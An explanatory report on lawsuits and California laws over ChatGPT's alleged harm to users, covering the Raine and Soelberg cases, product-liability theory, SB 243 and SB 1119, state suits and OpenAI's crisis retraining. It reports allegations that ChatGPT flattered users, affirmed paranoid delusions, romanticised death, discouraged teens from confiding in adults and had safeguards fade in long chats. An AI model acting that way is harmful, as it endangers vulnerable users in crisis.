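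### OpenAI's post of 26 August and its answer in court

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) on the day the Raines sued. The post does not name Adam but refers to recent "heartbreaking cases" of people who used ChatGPT during acute crises. OpenAI wrote that since early 2023 it had trained its models not to give self-harm instructions, to respond with empathy and to direct people to help, such as the 988 crisis line in the United States or Samaritans in Britain. Classifiers blocked replies that broke these rules, with stricter settings for minors and people who weren't logged in. ChatGPT suggested a break during very long sessions.

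If OpenAI's systems detected a user planning to harm someone else, a small team of reviewers read the conversation and could ban the account or, when the danger was imminent, contact the police. The company did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

OpenAI's most consequential admission was that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly give a crisis line's number when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that violates its own rules. OpenAI also acknowledged that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and let through replies they should have blocked. It said it was working on both problems, and it planned to add easier access to emergency services, contacts that users could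 choose in advance, parental controls, and perhaps a network of licensed therapists available through ChatGPT.

OpenAI filed its formal answer on 25 November, calling Adam's death a tragedy and denying that ChatGPT had caused it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reported OpenAI's claims that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts and other risk factors going back several years before he used it. According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), OpenAI also said Adam had told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted, in the days and weeks before he died.

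OpenAI also argued that "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" had caused or contributed to any harm, according to a press report reposted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The company pointed out that, in its terms of use, it prohibited users from asking ChatGPT for advice about self-harm and told them not to rely on the chatbot's output as their only source of facts.

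These accounts conflict less than they appear to. The Raines themselves say that ChatGPT sometimes included crisis resources in replies that then gave harmful information. It could have told Adam to get help 100 times and still have done what they allege. OpenAI's own post describes how a chatbot can do both in one conversation, so the number of referrals is better evidence that ChatGPT had safeguards than that they worked.

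The misuse argument has a similar weakness. Manufacturers generally have to design for misuse they can foresee. OpenAI has trained its models since 2023 to handle conversations about suicide, so it can hardly argue that such conversations were unforeseeable. But that training also helps OpenAI, because it is evidence that the company took care.

OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the Raines' complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, out of public view. In December it added that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. The Decoder reported that after OpenAI's answer, the Raines and their lawyer, Jay Edelson, again accused the company of releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about flattery and safety.

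### From one suit to 33

On 6 November 2025 the two organisations behind the Garcia case filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California. Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI Faces 7 Lawsuits Claiming ChatGPT Drove People to Suicide, Delusions* (2025) reported that they concerned six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. Those who died were Amaurie Lacey, 17, Zane Shamblin, 23, Joshua Enneking, 26, and Joe Ceccanti, 48. The three survivors, Jacob Irwin, Hannah Madden and Allan Brooks, say ChatGPT induced delusions in them. The Tech Justice Law Project says that between them they suffered involuntary commitment to hospital, debt and damage to their professional reputations. OpenAI said it was reviewing the filings.

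The plaintiffs in these suits claimed wrongful death, assisted suicide, involuntary manslaughter and negligence. Manslaughter and assisting a suicide are crimes, which private plaintiffs can't prosecute. But a plaintiff can argue that breaking a law meant to protect people is itself proof of negligence, a theory called negligence per se. Plaintiffs in four of the first eight cases proposed for coordination made this argument, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

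In December the lawsuits expanded to include the death of someone other than the chatbot's user. On 5 August 2025, in Greenwich, Connecticut, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after hundreds of hours of conversation with GPT-4o. First County Bank, which manages Adams's estate, sued OpenAI, Altman and OpenAI's partner Microsoft in San Francisco. The bank alleges that ChatGPT accepted each of Soelberg's paranoid ideas and built them into a world of conspiracies against him. On 29 December Soelberg's own estate sued OpenAI in federal court over his suicide.

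OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the second case in favour of the first. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. Federal judges may defer to a parallel state case only in exceptional circumstances, and Seeborg doubted that the state case would settle everything in the federal one. He reasoned, as quoted in Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, that a chatbot might encourage delusions in a way that leads to violence against others but not to suicide, or the reverse. OpenAI's knowledge of the two dangers might also differ, so it could have had a duty to warn of only one. He did not consider whether OpenAI was liable for either death. But according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), his decision ensured that a federal court would also take up questions of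 AI companies' liability, so state and federal courts could answer them differently.

The California cases had meanwhile moved into a coordinated proceeding, which puts similar lawsuits from several counties before one judge. Unlike in a class action, each plaintiff keeps a separate case and has to prove a separate injury. In San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated twelve cases, five from Los Angeles, five from San Francisco and one each from San Diego and Alameda counties. Their official name is *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, JCCP 5431. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) had counted 13, probably including a suit on the plaintiffs' list that Murphy left out because he lacked proof of proper notice.

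OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and First County Bank opposed it. Having one judge and one set of document requests would save the company much repetition. But Murphy also paused all twelve cases until a new judge took over, and the Raines had the oldest case and the most to lose from a delay. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgement, saying that first filings often leave out many of the circumstances.

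*OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported that there were about two dozen suits by July and that the plaintiffs' lawyers had told the court to expect 50 or more. In October the organisation now called Tech Justice Law, with other firms, filed four more in San Francisco and expected them to join the proceeding. Eight states sued OpenAI on the same day, and a day earlier a mother had brought a proposed class action over its collection of children's data, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 coordinated suits on 1 December, all before Judge Ethan Schulman. No other outlet has published a count to compare with it, but the figure fits the pace of filing since July.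 No trial date had yet been publicly reported.

One of the October cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, introduced dark ideas about life and suffering unprompted, and romanticised death after he disclosed suicidal thoughts in late March. Tech Justice Law (2026) maintains that he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause.

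OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so the conversations of late March and April must have involved a newer model, which the company had presented as safer. They took place seven months after OpenAI's post about long conversations. The Raines' case can be decided on what OpenAI did in 2024, but the Habibs' case will require a court to examine the measures OpenAI introduced after the Raines sued.

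Suits against OpenAI now also cover physical illness and violence. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy alleged that ChatGPT had drawn up a schedule for her to come off the medicine that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. In Florida, a woman widowed by the 2025 shooting at Florida State University claims that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI replied that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone. The two sides are also arguing about the First Amendment, so another Florida court may rule on the speech defence that Conway put off deciding in 2025.

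### Why "product or service" matters

Most of the coordinated suits claim both negligence and strict product liability. For negligence, a family has to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care. For strict liability, the family has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused harm, and the company can lose even if its staff were careful. The California Supreme Court adopted strict liability in 1963, reasoning that manufacturers should bear the cost of injuries from defective products because the people injured are in no position to prevent them.

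California courts have two tests for a defective design: whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and whether the design's risks outweighed its benefits. Under the second test, once a family shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. OpenAI might therefore have to justify GPT-4o's memory or warmth by comparing the model with a version that lacked them.

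All this applies only to products. OpenAI has argued in its court filings that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it beyond strict liability. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have typically treated software as a service. Courts have also been reluctant to call ideas products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court in California refused to hold a publisher strictly liable to two people who became gravely ill after relying on its mushroom guide.

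The families reply that they object to how OpenAI built ChatGPT, not to the ideas it expressed. This argument is stronger for some features than for others. Memory across chats, the lack of an automatic stop and the absence of age checks are engineering decisions that a court can examine without reading any conversations. Sycophancy is harder to classify because a chatbot flatters users only through what it writes. A judge who followed Conway's distinction between the app and its ideas could reasonably treat sycophancy as belonging to either.

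| | Strict liability for a defective design | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Does ChatGPT have to be a product? | Yes | No |
| What the family must prove about the company | That its design was defective, however careful its staff were | That it failed to take reasonable care |
| What internal records can show | The risks and benefits of the design, and safer alternatives | What staff knew and how they responded |
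| Safety improvements made after the harm | Can count as evidence of a defect | Not allowed as proof of carelessness |
| Proof that ChatGPT caused the harm | Required | Required |

If Schulman decides that ChatGPT is a service, the families will still have their negligence claims, which can succeed against a technology company. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. Schulman's decision therefore affects how much the families have to prove, and probably how much OpenAI would pay to settle, more than whether they can sue.

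Causation is the harder problem under either standard. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, which breaks the causal chain between a defendant's conduct and the death, although they recognise exceptions. Analysts cited by Hoodline (2025) consider causation and foreseeability unusually difficult to prove when the harm comes from an AI system's output. In California, the families need to show that ChatGPT contributed substantially to the deaths, not that it was the only cause, so Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts do not by themselves defeat his parents' case. But the jury will have to judge what would have happened without the chatbot, a question that studies of chatbot-linked delusions have been unable to answer.

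### How safety work becomes evidence

Before a trial, each side has to hand over relevant documents and let the other question its witnesses under oath, a process called discovery. In a case about a bad answer, the only relevant document might be one chat history, but a claim about design or carelessness involves many more of the company's internal records. To show that OpenAI cut its safety testing short in May 2024, the Raines need the original test schedule, the results, the testers' messages and a record of who approved the launch. To show that the company neglected suicide prevention in favour of features that kept people talking, they need to know how many people worked on each. In the petition that the San Francisco Superior Court granted, the plaintiffs' lawyers predicted terabytes of data and depositions of many corporate witnesses.

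Some of this evidence is already public. In its May review of the April 2025 update, OpenAI admitted overriding its testers' unease. The admission came too late to bear directly on Adam Raine's death, but Soelberg was still talking to GPT-4o that summer. His estate has to prove what OpenAI knew about the risk, and it can start with that admission. The 26 August post is useful to plaintiffs for similar reasons. OpenAI wrote that it had learned "over time" about safeguards failing in long conversations, and lawyers will want to know when it first learned this and whom it told.

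Decisions about individual accounts can also become evidence in court. Families of the victims of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, have sued OpenAI over the gunman's violent conversations with ChatGPT. According to Edelson PC (2026), which represents the families, OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert the police, and Altman has apologised publicly. In further suits in September, the families alleged that public relations executives, including chief global affairs officer Chris Lehane, overruled the safety team's recommendation to refer the account to the authorities. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI disputes this. If the allegation is true, the safety team did its job, and a written record of its advice could lead to OpenAI losing the case.

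This gives AI companies mixed incentives. If a company measures how often its model mishandles suicidal users, a plaintiff can later cite the results as proof that the company knew, but a company that measures nothing looks negligent, particularly once its competitors have started testing. California's rules of evidence bar lawyers from using a safety improvement made after an injury to prove negligence, so that companies are not discouraged from making repairs. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that this protection does not extend to strict liability. If ChatGPT is a product, the families could cite OpenAI's later safeguards as evidence that a safer design had been possible.

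The same records could help OpenAI. The company reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 gave poor answers in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o. Plaintiffs can argue from this that GPT-4o could have been safer, but OpenAI can present it as steady progress on a problem it takes seriously. Test results from before May 2024 might also show that the staff who approved GPT-4o had good reason to think it safe.

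AI companies have not published a breakdown of how many people worked on each kind of safety and who could overrule them. Discovery may eventually produce one, but the public may not see it, because courts often let companies keep commercially sensitive documents confidential before trial. If these cases settle, as Garcia's did, most of the records could stay with the lawyers.

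## California's chatbot law and the actions of regulators

A settlement can keep a company's safety records private, but California's SB 243 requires every company offering "companion chatbots" in the state to publish some of theirs. Senator Steve Padilla wrote the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025. Its main provisions took effect at the start of 2026. Regulators have mostly relied on consumer protection laws that predate chatbots by decades, using them to challenge what companies tell customers about their products.

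### What SB 243 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) imposes duties on any "operator", meaning anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California. The law sets no minimum company size, so a start-up with two employees has the same duties as OpenAI.

The law's central requirement covers users of all ages. An operator may not let a chatbot talk to anyone without maintaining a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. When a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the operator must show a notice referring them to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. The operator must also publish details of the protocol on its website.

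The law leaves nearly everything else about the protocol to the operator. It doesn't specify how many suicidal users a classifier has to catch, or how the chatbot should continue the conversation after giving the hotline number. If judged by OpenAI's count of referrals, ChatGPT would have done well even in Adam Raine's case. The duty to prevent harmful content is broader than the duty to refer, but a court would have to decide how many times a protocol can fail and still count as a protocol under the law.

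If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator has to tell users that it is artificial. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it also has to:

- tell the user that they are talking to AI
- remind them at least every three hours, if the conversation continues, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct

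New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, requires the three-hourly reminder that the chatbot isn't human for adults too.

The word "knows" matters because a company can avoid knowing a user's age by never asking. A separate California law, the Digital Age Assurance Act, closes part of this gap from 2027 by having phones and computers send apps the user's age bracket. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) explains that a developer that receives the signal counts as knowing the user's age range, even if it ignores the signal. Most teenagers will never see a three-hour reminder, which is for the small group who talk for hours. OpenAI puts teenagers' average time on ChatGPT at under 15 minutes a day, according to Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*.

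From July 2027, operators have to report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data online. They must describe their protocols, state how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year, and use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation. These will be the first such figures that companies have to disclose, but they will be hard to interpret. A company that reports twice as many referrals as the year before may have more users, more users in distress, or a classifier with a lower threshold. Companies don't have to report their total number of conversations or estimate how many people in danger they missed.

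Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for a court order, legal fees and damages equal to the actual loss or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The minimum makes a lawsuit possible when the loss is hard to measure in dollars, though it matters little when someone has died. The law leaves other legal duties in place, so a family can also sue for negligence or a defective product.

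### Does the law cover ChatGPT?

SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as one that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. This definition applies regardless of how the company markets the chatbot. The law excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help, as well as some video game characters and simple voice assistants.

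ChatGPT almost certainly fits the law's definition of a companion chatbot. People use it for more than homework and code, and it can remember a user from one chat to the next. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) states that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini can be companion chatbots, and notes that Sam Altman has promoted ChatGPT's ability to act like a friend. TechNet, an industry association that opposed the follow-up bill, read the definition the same way and complained about it. OpenAI supported that bill, which has the same definition, and presented its teen version of ChatGPT as putting the bill's principles into practice. None of this binds the courts, but a company would find it awkward to argue that a law does not cover its product after publicly applying the law to that product.

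### The vetoed bill and the ballot proposals

On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It would have barred companies from offering minors any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of behaviour such as encouraging self-harm or violence, or engaging in sexually explicit exchanges.

AB 1064 set a very demanding standard, because training cannot rule out bad answers from a language model. OpenAI could hardly have called such a failure unforeseeable after its August admission about long conversations. Newsom wrote that the bill might unintentionally ban minors from using these products, and he promised to work on another bill in 2026.

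Lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology groups had opposed AB 1064, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Common Sense Media, the bill's sponsor, blamed the industry for the veto in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation*. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025) did too, and pointed out that OpenAI had announced its plan for adults within 24 hours of the veto. Newsom's stated objection was a reasonable reading of the bill, and nobody outside his office can say whether that objection or the lobbying counted for more.

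Common Sense Media and OpenAI then prepared rival ballot measures. CalMatters (2026) reported that OpenAI's measure largely repeated existing law, while Common Sense Media's would have banned children from using some AI systems. On 9 January 2026 the two organisations merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. According to Common Sense Media (2026), the act would require companies to use age assurance, give parents control over their children's use, and prevent chatbots from manipulating children through emotional dependency or simulated romance. The act would also ban advertising targeted at children.

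The partnership didn't satisfy other child-safety groups. In March the Electronic Privacy Information Center and a coalition of advocates asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure, arguing that its protections were too narrow and that it would limit families' ability to sue (EPIC, 2026). They also objected to a company writing the rules for its own product. LAist quoted a critic who worried that the legislature would need a two-thirds majority to change the measure once voters had approved it. That would have been a problem even if the measure was good, because chatbots had changed considerably in just the year since Adam Raine's death. The sponsors halted the campaign, and legislators used the measure as a starting point for SB 1119.

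### Adam's Law

Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. The law is named after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI. OpenAI supported the bill. Most of its requirements take effect in July 2027.

The final text of *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires operators to determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator must assess the risks to children, take reasonable measures against them and document both. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy when it released the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Under SB 1119, it would at least have to record what it had tested for and how, but it could still choose the tests.

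The law also sets defaults that only a parent can change. A minor gets at most one hour per session and two hours a day, with no push notifications. Memory of earlier chats is off, but 16- and 17-year-olds can have it on by default if the operator has controls to keep its safeguards from degrading. Legislators evidently had long conversations in mind, because one control they suggest is a limit on the number of turns.

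Operators must also take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious, flattering the child excessively, encouraging emotional reliance, or discouraging the child from telling an adult about a health or safety concern. Several of these behaviors match allegations in the Raine complaint.

Under California's law, a chatbot operator that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm by a child can either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or connect the child directly to a crisis helpline. It must try to notify a parent only if it knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations, and it must then keep the relevant chats for at least three years. This is weaker than some reports suggest. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’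 social media* (Lecher, 2026) reported that operators would have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

SB 1119 became milder in several ways over the summer. The June draft required yearly audits and a parental alert within 12 hours, and it let public prosecutors and harmed children seek punitive damages. The final version requires the first independent audit by January 2029 and another every two years, exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue until 2032, and drops punitive damages. It is stricter on push notifications, which it turns off by default, while the June draft restricted them to certain hours. Gizmodo covered a report that Altman had tried to lobby Newsom shortly before the bill passed. It couldn't establish whether he had influenced any changes, and a person familiar with the matter denied that the two men had spoken directly that week.

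A child who suffers actual harm can sue, but emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress. Public prosecutors can sue without showing that a child was harmed, and can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. The total could be very large for a company with millions of young users.

The law also appears to contain a drafting mistake. It deletes SB 243's special duties towards minors, including the three-hour reminder, without setting a date, so under California's usual rule the deletion takes effect on 1 January 2027. The replacement duties don't begin until July. In the six months between, operators would apparently have no duty under either law to remind children to take a break. The suicide protocol would still apply, and OpenAI and its competitors could keep their reminders voluntarily.

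Both laws focus on children and suicide. Neither has a specific rule about delusions, psychosis or mania, and the new limits on flattery protect only minors. An adult whose chatbot endorses a conspiracy theory for three weeks has almost no protection under either law unless they also express suicidal thoughts.

### Objections about speech, privacy and access to help

The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, argued that the June draft's ban on "excessively sycophantic" replies was too vague to obey and might violate the First Amendment. A company unsure where praise becomes flattery may train its chatbot to avoid both. The Assembly committee's staff replied that free speech rights belong to people, and that a model generating text one piece at a time isn't conveying a message that any person chose. They cited the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's view that the government can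 stop an AI that is operating on its own. But they also quoted other legal scholars who argue that a model's output may well convey the ideas of individuals or small groups outside the AI companies if those people carefully shape its answers to reflect their own views.

The final text replaced the disputed definition with praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context", which is hardly more precise. SB 243 is easier to defend in court because it mostly requires notices and a procedure, while SB 1119 restricts what a chatbot may express to a child. Courts generally examine restrictions on content more strictly.

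Age checks create a privacy problem for adults, who may have to reveal personal information so that a company can identify children. SB 1119 requires operators to rely first on the age bracket from a user's device, which doesn't identify the person. A company can avoid determining ages if it applies the children's restrictions to all users. Children lose some privacy too, because a chatbot could alert a parent, and a teenager might stop confiding in it as a result. The law requires operators to warn children that a parent could be alerted, tell them when they send an alert, and withhold any alert that would put the child at risk of serious harm.

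A technology industry coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce had a different privacy complaint, arguing that the draft's limits on using children's data amounted to a blanket ban. Legislators responded by explicitly permitting uses needed to run the service, protect users and defend legal claims.

The strictest rules might also cut off a teenager who has nobody else to talk to. Newsom raised a similar objection to AB 1064, and OpenAI's *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) argued for preserving access to learning tools and to memory, which it said helps ChatGPT recognise worrying patterns. SB 1119 expressly lets chatbots give children age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying, but its time limits have no exception for a child whose hour runs out during a crisis. The operator still has to offer a crisis referral, but some teenagers will talk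 to a chatbot because they don't want to ring a helpline.

TechNet objected that California was replacing SB 243 before anyone knew whether it worked. The first annual reports aren't due until July 2027, just as the new duties begin. The criticism is fair, but waiting for those reports might not have helped much, since no one can tell from a count of referrals whether the law prevented harm.

OpenAI opposed AB 1064, which would have made it liable for what its model was capable of, and supported SB 1119, which mainly requires measures that OpenAI had already begun to introduce. This difference largely explains its positions. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, ten days before it wrote to Newsom in support of SB 1119. In *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, O'Leary (2026) praised the bill's audits, parental tools and age checks, but wrote that further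 study could improve some of its provisions.

### Orders, letters and promises from 2025

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they tested companion chatbots for harm to children, made money from users' engagement, enforced age limits and handled personal data. The FTC was using an existing power to study an industry, so it wasn't accusing any company of breaking the law.

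Its subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 were more serious, because they were part of an investigation of possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported in October that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. The reported subjects go well beyond wellbeing and teenagers. Both companies had recently disclosed misbehaviour by their AI agents.

State attorneys general began by sending letters to companies. In August 2025, 44 of them warned 12 companies about chatbots having sexual conversations with children, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025). In December, 42 attorneys general sent 13 companies a list of 16 demands, which also covered the effects of sycophancy and delusions on adults. They called sycophantic and delusional replies "dark patterns",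 a consumer law term for designs that undermine users' ability to choose freely. If courts agree, flattery could itself be an unlawful business practice.

The letters don't have the force of law. They do make it harder for a company to claim later that nobody had warned it.

| Measure | Does California law require it? |
|---|---|
| Suicide protocol and crisis referral for all users | Yes, since January 2026 |
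| Age checks, or children's protections for everyone | Yes, from 2027 |
| Default limits on minors' time, memory and notifications | Yes, from July 2027 |
| Alert to a parent about an imminent threat | No, if the child gets a direct connection to a helpline |
| Independent child-safety audit | Yes, by 2029 for larger companies |
| Tests for sycophantic or delusional replies to adults before release | No, but the attorneys general urged it |
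| A procedure for recalling a harmful model | No, but the attorneys general urged it |
| Safety decisions separate from decisions about revenue | No, but the attorneys general urged it |
| A policy on when to contact the police, parents or clinicians | No, but the attorneys general urged it |

California and Delaware had more power over OpenAI than other states did because it is headquartered in California and incorporated in Delaware. Their attorneys general could have blocked its plan to restructure as a more conventional company. In September 2025, both attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about Adam Raine's death and the killing in Connecticut. They let the restructuring go ahead in October after OpenAI made several commitments, including that a safety committee of its nonprofit parent could halt the release of a model. The commitments concern who makes decisions and are vague about teenagers,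 with no requirement for any particular crisis response or parental control.

In June 2026 a coalition of state attorneys general, led by New York and California, began a formal investigation of OpenAI. The issues under investigation include engagement, data practices and safeguards for children, older people and other vulnerable users, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*. OpenAI told Bloomberg Government that it was cooperating (*OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026).

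### Florida's claim that OpenAI deceived the public

Kentucky sued Character Technologies early in 2026, in what Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) described as the first state action against an AI chatbot. On 1 June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It also sued Altman personally, alleging that he and the company had aggressively marketed ChatGPT while concealing serious risks, Fortune (2026) reported.

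Florida begins its deception complaint by citing OpenAI's web page for parents and responding, "Not so." According to PPC Land, the state also quotes LinkedIn advertisements that assured parents ChatGPT had "always-on teen safety protections" and additional parental controls.

Florida then has to show that the facts were different. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the state alleges that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, helped users plan killings and offered instructions to children who were considering suicide. It also alleges that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings and collected children's data without meaningful parental oversight. On reliability, the state cites an international study in which about 45% of chatbots' answers about the news had errors or misrepresented the reporting.

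The Florida Attorney General's case is based on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. Under such laws, a statement is generally deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. The act also allows claims against executives who directed or knowingly permitted the deception, according to theinnovationattorney's *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*. The Attorney General wants damages on behalf of Florida residents and an end to the practices.

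This approach avoids the hardest part of a wrongful-death case, which is proving what caused the death. The Raines have to prove that ChatGPT contributed substantially to their son's suicide, whereas Florida can win on its deception claim by proving that OpenAI misled parents about the product.

But some of Florida's evidence doesn't contradict the statements Florida quotes. An adult's use of ChatGPT to plan a shooting doesn't show that its protections for teenagers were off. The news study covered several companies' chatbots, so its average isn't a finding about ChatGPT. Courts also tend to treat broad statements, such as that safety is core to a company's mission, as boasts that no reasonable buyer relies on. The phrase "always-on" is easier to challenge because it is specific. A parent could take it to mean that the protections keep working however long a child chats, and OpenAI had admitted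 in August 2025 that they might not. OpenAI can answer that "always-on" means only that a teenager can't switch the protections off, and that it published the limitation itself.

### The eight suits of October 2026

On 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed similar suits in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix found that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages. Nine state courts, including Florida's, could still reach different conclusions. Of the eight states, all but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), whereas the states' litigation against Meta in 2023 involved 42 attorneys general. The partisan divide may reflect strategy more than disagreement about the harm, since Democratic New York and California are leading the investigation of OpenAI.

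The states repeat the allegation of deception and add complaints about data collection and autonomous agents. Montana also brings claims under its privacy law, and Iowa brings a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of agents. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents, friends or the authorities.

OpenAI replied that it had built protections for young users that many competitors lack, such as parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. It said that ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over and that anyone under 18 needs a parent's permission. It also repeated its figure for how many teenagers use ChatGPT for learning and similar purposes, but that figure describes typical use, while the states are suing over exceptional cases. OpenAI said it would rather work with states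 on rules for the whole industry than on rules for one company. The states have a recent reason to prefer lawsuits, since Meta agreed in August to an $18 billion settlement and stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram.

The states also cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, which they say helped create a false appearance of safety. The best-known pledge of that kind was for the Superalignment team's work on future systems, and it would not have improved the chatbot's answers to suicidal teenagers. To use it as proof of deception, the states would have to persuade a court that ordinary customers knew of the pledge and understood it as a promise about the chatbot their children use.

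## Retraining ChatGPT to respond to people in crisis

SB 243 requires a protocol for suicidal users but leaves the quality of the replies to the company, so ChatGPT's replies to a person in crisis depend mainly on how OpenAI trained the model. On 3 October 2025, ten days before Newsom signed the law, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5, after retraining it for such conversations. The retraining, which OpenAI explained later that month in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), covered psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance.

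### Defining a bad answer

OpenAI began by mapping the kinds of harm a reply could do. For each subject it wrote a detailed guide, which it calls a taxonomy, describing the signs to look for in a conversation and what good and bad answers look like. The guide on emotional reliance separates healthy use of the chatbot from an exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, obligations or wellbeing. The guide on mental health covers psychosis, mania and isolated delusions. OpenAI started with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with severe symptoms, and it thought its existing work on suicide already dealt with the most acute depression.

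The company also revised the Model Spec to say that models should respect users' relationships with other people, avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be linked to distress, respond safely and with empathy to possible signs of delusion or mania, and pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk. OpenAI described these as longstanding goals that it was making more explicit.

OpenAI published two sample answers. In one, a user says they prefer talking to AI over talking to people. ChatGPT thanks them, says it is meant to add to what people offer, not replace it, and asks what makes these chats easier. In the other, a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. ChatGPT acknowledges the fear but says plainly that no aircraft can do this. It offers breathing and grounding exercises, suggests talking to a professional, a friend or a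 doctor, gives the 988 crisis line, and asks which part feels most frightening.

### Estimating how many users are in crisis

OpenAI then estimated that in a given week, 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment. These groups overlap, so the percentages can't be added to get a total.

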